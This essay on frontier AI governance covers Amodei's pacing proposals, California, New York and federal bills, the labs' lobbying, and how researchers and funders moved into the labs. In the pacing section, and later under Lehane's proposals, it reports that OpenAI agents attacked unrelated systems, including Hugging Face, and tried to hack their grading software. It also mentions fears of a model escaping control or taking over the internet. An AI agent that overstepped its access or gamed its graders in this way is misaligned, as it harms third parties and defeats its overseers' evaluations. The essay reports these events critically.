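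In the administration's defence, it acted within days, while Congress had failed to pass a law in three years. But the system mainly affects companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", as one of Axios's sources put it, and Chinese developers do not want that. Under the framework's own terms, it should also not be read as restricting open models that have already been released.

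### From pausing to pacing

In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop particular models, but by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

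He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and METR's team got desks there as a result. The other two steps require agreement from others. For China, Anthropic has suggested something like the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

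Many people had called for a pause in a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Amodei still thinks this made little sense then, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He writes that studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

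This is a fair criticism of the letter, but other researchers had a better idea that year. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that labs pause only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, which would give each pause a clear purpose. The developer would stop some of its work and tell the other labs, which would stop similar work. They would all study the problem and add safeguards before resuming. Anthropic had promised something similar a few weeks earlier in its first scaling policy, though only for its own models.

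Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to make labs pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any one of them failed. Governments could also require it by law. Alaga and Schuett worried most about antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Amodei likewise writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

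Unlike coordinated pausing, which begins when a model fails a test, pacing would limit the speed of progress even when models pass every test. Amodei wants this partly because progress could become too fast to leave time for testing. The similarities between the two ideas are not good evidence that he borrowed from GovAI, because anyone who wants rivals to slow down together will face the same questions about who goes first and whether it is legal.

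On November 30, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. Under the speed limit, a lab might have to wait for a set period before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

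Anthropic has started to do this voluntarily, but only for 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's point that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used part of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which it presumably should have done anyway. Still, the delay is better evidence than another essay would be that Amodei means what he says about pacing.

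Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, does not think it is enough, though he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should not stop states from going further. Amodei's larger strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the front and its good example leads other labs to follow. Mowshowitz thinks this also leads them towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

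Anthropic came closest to real licensing in the November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block a model's release, training or use inside the company. He wants officials to follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which sounds like a comment on what happened to Fable 5. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested only that a licence for development might be a useful addition.

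He is unlikely to get such a law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

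## What did the companies do when the ideas became bills?

A company's response to a bill is better evidence of what regulation it will accept than an essay praising regulation, because a bill has exact wording and a date for the vote. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have put many of the researchers' ideas into bills. OpenAI tended to oppose the early state bills and accept them later. Anthropic was more receptive to state regulation, but in 2026 it drafted a federal bill that many of its usual allies thought was weaker than one already in Congress.

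### What SB 1047 contained

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which combined more of the research ideas than any of the laws that followed:

- It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.
- Developers had to write a "safety and security protocol", test whether a model could cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and be able to shut it down.
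- Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the clusters this applied to as capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, one of these would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under 12 days.
- A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications.
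- The state would build a public computing cluster called CalCompute, much as the 2020 report on trustworthy AI had wanted governments to pay for academics' computing power.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed adding compulsory outside audits.

The bill contained no windfall clause and did not require a licence, though early versions came fairly close to requiring one. In a May 2024 letter, SIIA (2024) and other trade associations objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before starting to train a covered model. But the developer would have made this determination itself, without needing the government's permission.

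### What the labs asked for

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It noted that the bill's safety protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. So the bill would have legally required the labs to do much of what they had promised.

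Anthropic objected mainly that the state could sue a developer over an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own scaling policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. They wanted the state to require only that each developer publish a plan and tell the truth about it. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

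Anthropic justified this by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts would not blame a manufacturer if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so it should have a duty to try. This is a good argument for liability, but it doesn't justify relying on liability so heavily. The damages from an engineered pandemic would bankrupt any company many times over, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the worst harms.

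Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's requests:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill in late August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Before any harm, let the state act only over missing or dishonest plans, or an imminent catastrophe | Narrower powers, but the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |
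| Let the quality of a developer's plan affect its liability | Adopted |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours kept |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Broad protections kept |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not ask him to sign. It also said that stricter rules, like those for aerospace, might make sense in as little as two or three years. Amodei asked for rules modelled on aviation 22 months later, roughly when Anthropic had predicted.

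On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government, which had the expertise, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It wanted states to keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI spent most of the letter arguing that California should not be the one to impose the bill's safety duties, and hardly discussed whether those duties were good ones.

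DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reported that former OpenAI employees rejected this reasoning. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing an actual bill. OpenAI could reply that Altman had always meant federal regulation. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in theory, but doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so Anthropic's doubts look justified.

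Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta, which publishes its models' weights, worried mainly that developers would be liable for what other people did with an open model. Meta had a point, because a developer can't shut down copies that others have already downloaded, but the bill required a shutdown only for copies the developer controlled.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected mainly to the threshold. He thought a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky.

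This argument was a version of the case against compute thresholds that researchers were already debating. But it was an odd reason for doing nothing, since a law that covers only some dangerous models is usually better than no law. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California did have a role in regulating threats to national security.

It is hard to know how much the companies' lobbying affected Governor Gavin Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had also urged him to veto the bill, and their opposition may have mattered more to an ambitious governor than a letter from OpenAI.

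### The state laws that passed

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's liability rule, audits and checks on cloud customers.

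SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter more than it does SB 1047. Both the letter and SB 53 let the developer decide what goes into its plan, have the state enforce publication and honesty, and use the same 15-day period. Anthropic may have influenced the compromise, though the academics gave similar advice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, before the final vote.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's rules by following the EU's AI code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI originally opposed and has since tried to toughen. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

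New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the closest any of these state laws came to a power to block models, and Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed before signing the act in December. The final law is much like California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Jack Clark of Anthropic had worried that the June version was too broad, but both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one.

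Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. In early June, OpenAI (2026) listed the bill among the laws it supported, after the legislature had passed it. The governor signed it in July.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers agree to write a framework, test for severe risks, use outside evaluators and report incidents. European officials had therefore adopted much the same measures as the labs' own frameworks, but with a regulator to check compliance.

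OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, though Google complained that the code and the AI Act could slow down AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

The companies have to follow the AI Act whether they sign or not, so a signature is limited evidence of enthusiasm. Some had also tried to weaken the act earlier. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, OpenAI had lobbied against parts of it that would have increased oversight.

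### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption can matter more to a lab than what the federal law requires, because a weak federal law that overrides state laws leaves the lab with fewer duties than before.

In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from "overly burdensome state laws". Google also asked the administration to override state rules on frontier AI. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in place of the state ones.

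Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the ban, which annoyed the White House. In June, Amodei proposed a national transparency standard as an alternative (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's opposition was probably not decisive, but the company did lose some goodwill with the administration over it.

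By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic would accept a federal override of state AI laws under certain conditions. OpenAI would accept one once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic first wanted a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The two conditions sound similar but differ in how strong the federal law would have to be.

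In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent safety audits. It would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the laws in California, New York and Illinois could all be affected.

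Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it "net-negative as written". *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and the labor movement. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

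### OpenAI asks for compulsory rules

OpenAI published a federal blueprint the same week as the June draft. It proposed what it called "reverse federalism," in which states try out rules first, and Congress then adopts the common ones and overrides state laws on the same risks. OpenAI now praised California for going first, although in 2024 it had told the state to leave frontier safety to Congress.

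The blueprint proposes yearly independent audits and, once the government has enough experts, a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before release. It says CAISI should not "approve or block deployments", and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's later statements say little about whether CAISI could stop a release.

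Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, read the blueprint line by line and found that the evaluation would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer go ahead. Khan was also worried about the timing of the override, because Congress could cancel the state laws immediately, before there are agreed methods for measuring some of the risks the federal system is supposed to cover, such as loss of control. There could be several years with neither set of rules in force. OpenAI does say in the blueprint that the override should come only with the complete framework "in place", though Congress would have to define what that meant.

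On September 9 OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills:

1. SB 813 would let the state designate independent organizations to assess AI risks.
2. AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors, including rules on independence.
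3. SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for chatbots that act as companions to young people.
4. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. But all four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to win any votes there. Stanciuc reports that Newsom signed two of them on the Tuesday, a day before OpenAI published its announcement. OpenAI's support may have helped with the other two.

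Lehane also wants companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the rule would have applied to OpenAI.

A week later, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. OpenAI had asked for such audits in June but had not endorsed a bill that included them.

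OpenAI's position in Massachusetts is harder to follow. A bill there would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* says that in early September Anthropic supported the AI rules, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. Six days after that report, Lehane said OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. OpenAI may have changed its position that week, or it may have supported the audits but not the four-month schedule.

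### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was real and told Politico that it represented the framework the company had published in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

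Even then, the Commerce Department could not simply order a developer to stop. It would have to make a detailed case in federal court, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

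Evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license evaluators and set standards for them.

The draft kept the court case and left out the stronger options for evaluators that Anthropic had included in its June framework, such as random assignment. Any company would compromise to get a bill through Congress, but Anthropic made these compromises before negotiations had really begun, and most of them favored Anthropic.

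The draft's override of state laws drew the most anger. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would cancel the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set its own safety standards, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

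Anthropic had some reasonable answers. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the danger threshold came straight from California law, that the draft left child protection and liability to the states, and that the government would keep its other powers, such as export controls (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He wanted courts involved because officials could abuse a power to halt models. This fear had a precedent, since the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June. Hashim also credited the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act's on security and automated AI research.

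Mowshowitz replied that a court should review the decision after the government stops the model, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone. This seems right for a model that might escape or help start a pandemic. A few weeks of lost sales are a real cost, but a company can recover from them.

The draft also departed less from Anthropic's earlier position than its critics suggested. In 2024, Anthropic wanted California to act before any harm occurred only if plans were missing or dishonest, or if a catastrophe was imminent. The draft bill was not much bolder than that, although Anthropic's essays had become much bolder in the meantime.

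Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino had promised to revise the override and said it was probably time to look at the danger threshold again. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should not stop states from going further. Public criticism from safety advocates seems to have changed Anthropic's position on this point, though the company has not yet published a revised bill.

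### Political spending

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Stan (2026) noted in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the group was paying to have state AI laws overridden while OpenAI praised the states under the name of reverse federalism.

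The group, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman helps fund, made Alex Bores one of its first targets. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supports, and was running for Congress. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Brockman made his donations personally, but OpenAI's statements would be easier to believe if its president were not funding campaigns against the people who write the laws it supports.

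In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes broad federal overrides. The donation matched Anthropic's public statements at the time, but not the override it included in its draft bill a few months later. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections, which is consistent with its open opposition to most of these rules.

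*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported just before the November elections that OpenAI was planning another policy push after the vote.

### Bills and companies

A dash means that a company was silent or that its public position is unclear.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Changed: no support without amendments, then cautiously favorable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
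| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed the ten-year ban | Wanted relief from state laws | Wanted an override | Wanted an override |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with complaints | Refused |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported before the final vote | Changed: opposed, then supported | – | Called it a positive step after it became law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Changed: had doubts, then welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | – | – |
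| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | – | Supported | – | – |
| Massachusetts bill (2026) | Supported | Unclear: reportedly opposed, but says it supports the audits | Opposed | – |
| Four California bills (2026) | – | Changed: supported all four, some after declining to endorse them | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress (2026) | Circulated its own draft | Supported parts | – | – |

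## How did people and money carry the ideas into the companies?

By the time legislators started writing bills in 2024, several of the researchers behind these ideas had taken jobs at the labs, mostly to work on the same subjects. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the research and had held a seat on OpenAI's board for about four years, and one of its founders would soon join Anthropic.

### Researchers who joined the labs

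| Person | Before the move | Lab | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI researcher who led the 2018 report on malicious use | OpenAI, 2018–2024 | Policy research, outside testing of models |
| Cullen O'Keefe | GovAI intern, then law student | OpenAI, 2019–2024 | Windfall clause, legal and policy research |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder of GovAI | OpenAI, 2021–2023 | Safety standards, regulation, international cooperation |
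| Allan Dafoe | Founder of GovAI | DeepMind, since 2021 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, frontier policy |
| Toby Shevlane | GovAI researcher who wrote about structured access | DeepMind, from 2022 | Main paper on dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI policy director who co-wrote "Regulatory Markets" | Anthropic, since 2021 | Co-founder, policy |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy who helped devise scaling policies | Anthropic, since 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |

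Brundage had recommended red teams in the 2018 report, and at OpenAI he was able to set some up. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he writes that his teams started the company's program for outside red teaming and led the work on its first several "system cards", the reports that describe a new model's tests and risks. He may overstate his teams' role, as people tend to do in farewell letters. OpenAI kept publishing system cards after he left, so the practice did not depend on him.

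O'Keefe had led effective altruism groups at Harvard before he joined OpenAI. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (2020), he divided the policy team's work into advocacy within OpenAI, published research, and advocacy to governments and other companies. When a reader asked what he would advise the US president to do, he suggested relaxing antitrust law for companies that cooperate on AI safety. Amodei faced the same antitrust problem six years later when he wanted labs to slow down together.

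UKTN (2025) reports that Leung spent almost three years as GovAI's head of research and partnerships before she moved to OpenAI in 2021. She rose to lead its governance team. According to the AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*, she led OpenAI's work on safety standards and on ways to regulate the most advanced systems. While at OpenAI, she was also one of the main writers of the 2023 paper on regulation.

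Dafoe wrote papers with DeepMind employees before joining the company. CSER's *Allan Dafoe* says that early on he led a team there on long-term strategy and governance. By July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance, a role that he says in *Select Recorded Talks* included overseeing dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and safeguards. Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. A governance researcher had therefore joined the lab before it adopted a policy in his area. This is about as good as evidence from careers gets, though Google DeepMind might have followed its competitors without him.

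People do not simply carry one idea from place to place. Shevlane made his name with structured access, but his best-known work at DeepMind was about evaluations. Clark took ideas from one lab to another, most clearly regulatory markets. His newsletter also listed compulsory structured access as a policy option, though he may not have favored it.

Dafoe kept a leading role at GovAI after he joined DeepMind, which worried some people. A reader commenting on GovAI's 2021 announcement that it was leaving Oxford, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped to run it. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest in a decision would stay out of it, and that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". That reply is not entirely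 reassuring, because avoiding such judgments is also a way to avoid offending companies. But in 2023 GovAI's Markus Anderljung led the paper that called for rules on frontier models, so Dafoe's two roles did not stop GovAI from addressing regulation.

### Moves out of the labs

Dangerous-capability testing partly began with people who had left a lab. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people want, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started the center's evaluation project, which became METR. When the project tested OpenAI's GPT-4, its leaders understood the technology better than most outsiders did, but they were not complete outsiders themselves because they had worked at the company.

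Christiano later joined the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director of the foundation that controls it. He also joined the committee that oversees safety across the company, according to the foundation's announcement. He is still a senior adviser at CAISI, but takes no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work involving OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it also prevents CAISI from using one of the field's best-known evaluation experts to evaluate models.

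Leung left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023. She is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she divides her time between the institute and Downing Street. The institute also recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

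O'Keefe left OpenAI in 2024, after four and a half years there according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*, and became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, founder Christoph Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of the code of practice. Two former LawAI researchers joined that office in 2025. Labs, evaluators and regulators therefore now draw some of their staff from the same small group.

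### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. In return, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it cared more about the partnership than about what OpenAI would do with the money. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs most likely to matter if transformative AI came soon, and it wanted to help shape how OpenAI approached safety. Karnofsky would encourage technical work on safety and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI, which it was funding too. This is unusually direct evidence because the funder wrote down in advance that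 it wanted to bring a set of concerns into a company.

It is harder to show that the plan worked. Openness is the best test, because Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI about it. OpenAI at first emphasized distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. OpenAI later became much more secretive. Karnofsky was one of four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018, and he was still on the board when the company held back GPT-2 and when it began selling access to GPT-3. But Open Philanthropy had noticed OpenAI moving towards its view before making the grant. The employees Shevlane interviewed also attributed the GPT-2 decision largely to their own alarm at what the model could write.

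Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now his wife and Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships, but it also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs were most important, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, the lab it funded.

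The blogger Ben Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted a respected funder to endorse it as a safety project. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must be getting something else. Open Philanthropy partly supports him by saying that OpenAI had plenty of other funding. But OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal, so the funder seems to have wanted the arrangement at least as much as the company did.

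The connection continued after the grant ended. OpenAI (2021) announced in September 2021 that Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and a former Open Philanthropy employee, was joining its board. Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, according to a copy of her Wikipedia article on doc.surf.

Toner also sat on GovAI's new five-member advisory board, which Ben Garfinkel, then GovAI's acting director, listed in his review of 2021. The others were Dafoe of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (who has since joined METR), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director. So three of the five people advising the field's best-known institute worked at a frontier lab or sat on the board of one, and a fourth worked for the institute's funder.

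In November 2023, Toner and McCauley were among the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that he had earlier berated Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. Employees and investors wanted him back. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Board seats gave people from the governance field the formal power to remove a chief executive, but they didn't have enough support to keep him out.

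### Grants to the institutes

Open Philanthropy gave more to research institutes than to OpenAI. Its main grants included:

- up to about £13.4 million over three years for FHI in 2018, much of which depended on FHI managing to hire people
- $55 million over five years for CSET
- part of the $3.8 million that GovAI raised in 2021, along with Jaan Tallinn and other donors

These grants funded several people who later joined or advised labs, but their effects were slower and less predictable than those of a board seat. Open Philanthropy could not have known in 2018 which researchers OpenAI would want to hire, and some of them might have found other funding without the grants.

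Some recipients refused money from the companies they studied. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment. GovAI, whose work is policy research rather than model testing, also had a policy of not accepting money from private companies. Such policies remove an obvious conflict of interest, but they make an organization more dependent on donors. Open Philanthropy was the first donor Garfinkel thanked, and one of its chief executives at the time was married to the president of Anthropic.

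### Karnofsky and the scaling policy

Karnofsky helped invent responsible scaling policies, though METR usually gets the credit, including from Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Because he was the husband of Anthropic's president, the company's adoption of the idea is weaker evidence that outsiders can change a lab.

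After leaving Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky spent some time at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he wrote about the principles behind such policies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He led the work on the February 2026 version, in which Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

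Karnofsky gives some of the best inside evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. He believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Besides good research, this required engineers to build filters into the company's products, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models to use the same protections. A written policy gave busy people in different departments a common goal. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth so much effort. He also worries that the policy made Anthropic focus too much on preventing theft of its models and too little on ordinary computer security.

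He pushed to loosen the policy because he saw no way to meet its next level of requirements in time. Protecting models against government hackers might have meant pausing development for years, and he did not think Anthropic should do that alone. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted scaling policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, build agreement about the dangers, and give governments something to copy.

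METR's 2023 explanation partly supports Karnofsky. METR suggested an escape clause for a careful company whose competitors were rushing ahead, but a company that used it was supposed to admit publicly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because a company may become unable to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous.

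Critics have pointed out that Karnofsky's family has a great deal of money in Anthropic. That means the person responsible for a policy meant to restrain the company also has a large stake in its success. This is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Advisers and trustees

Amodei still consults people from this circle. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thanks three people, Dafoe, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, all of whom once worked at FHI. At Open Philanthropy in 2017, Beckstead handled a $3.75 million grant to an AI risk research group, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After CSET, Matheny went on to lead the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute.

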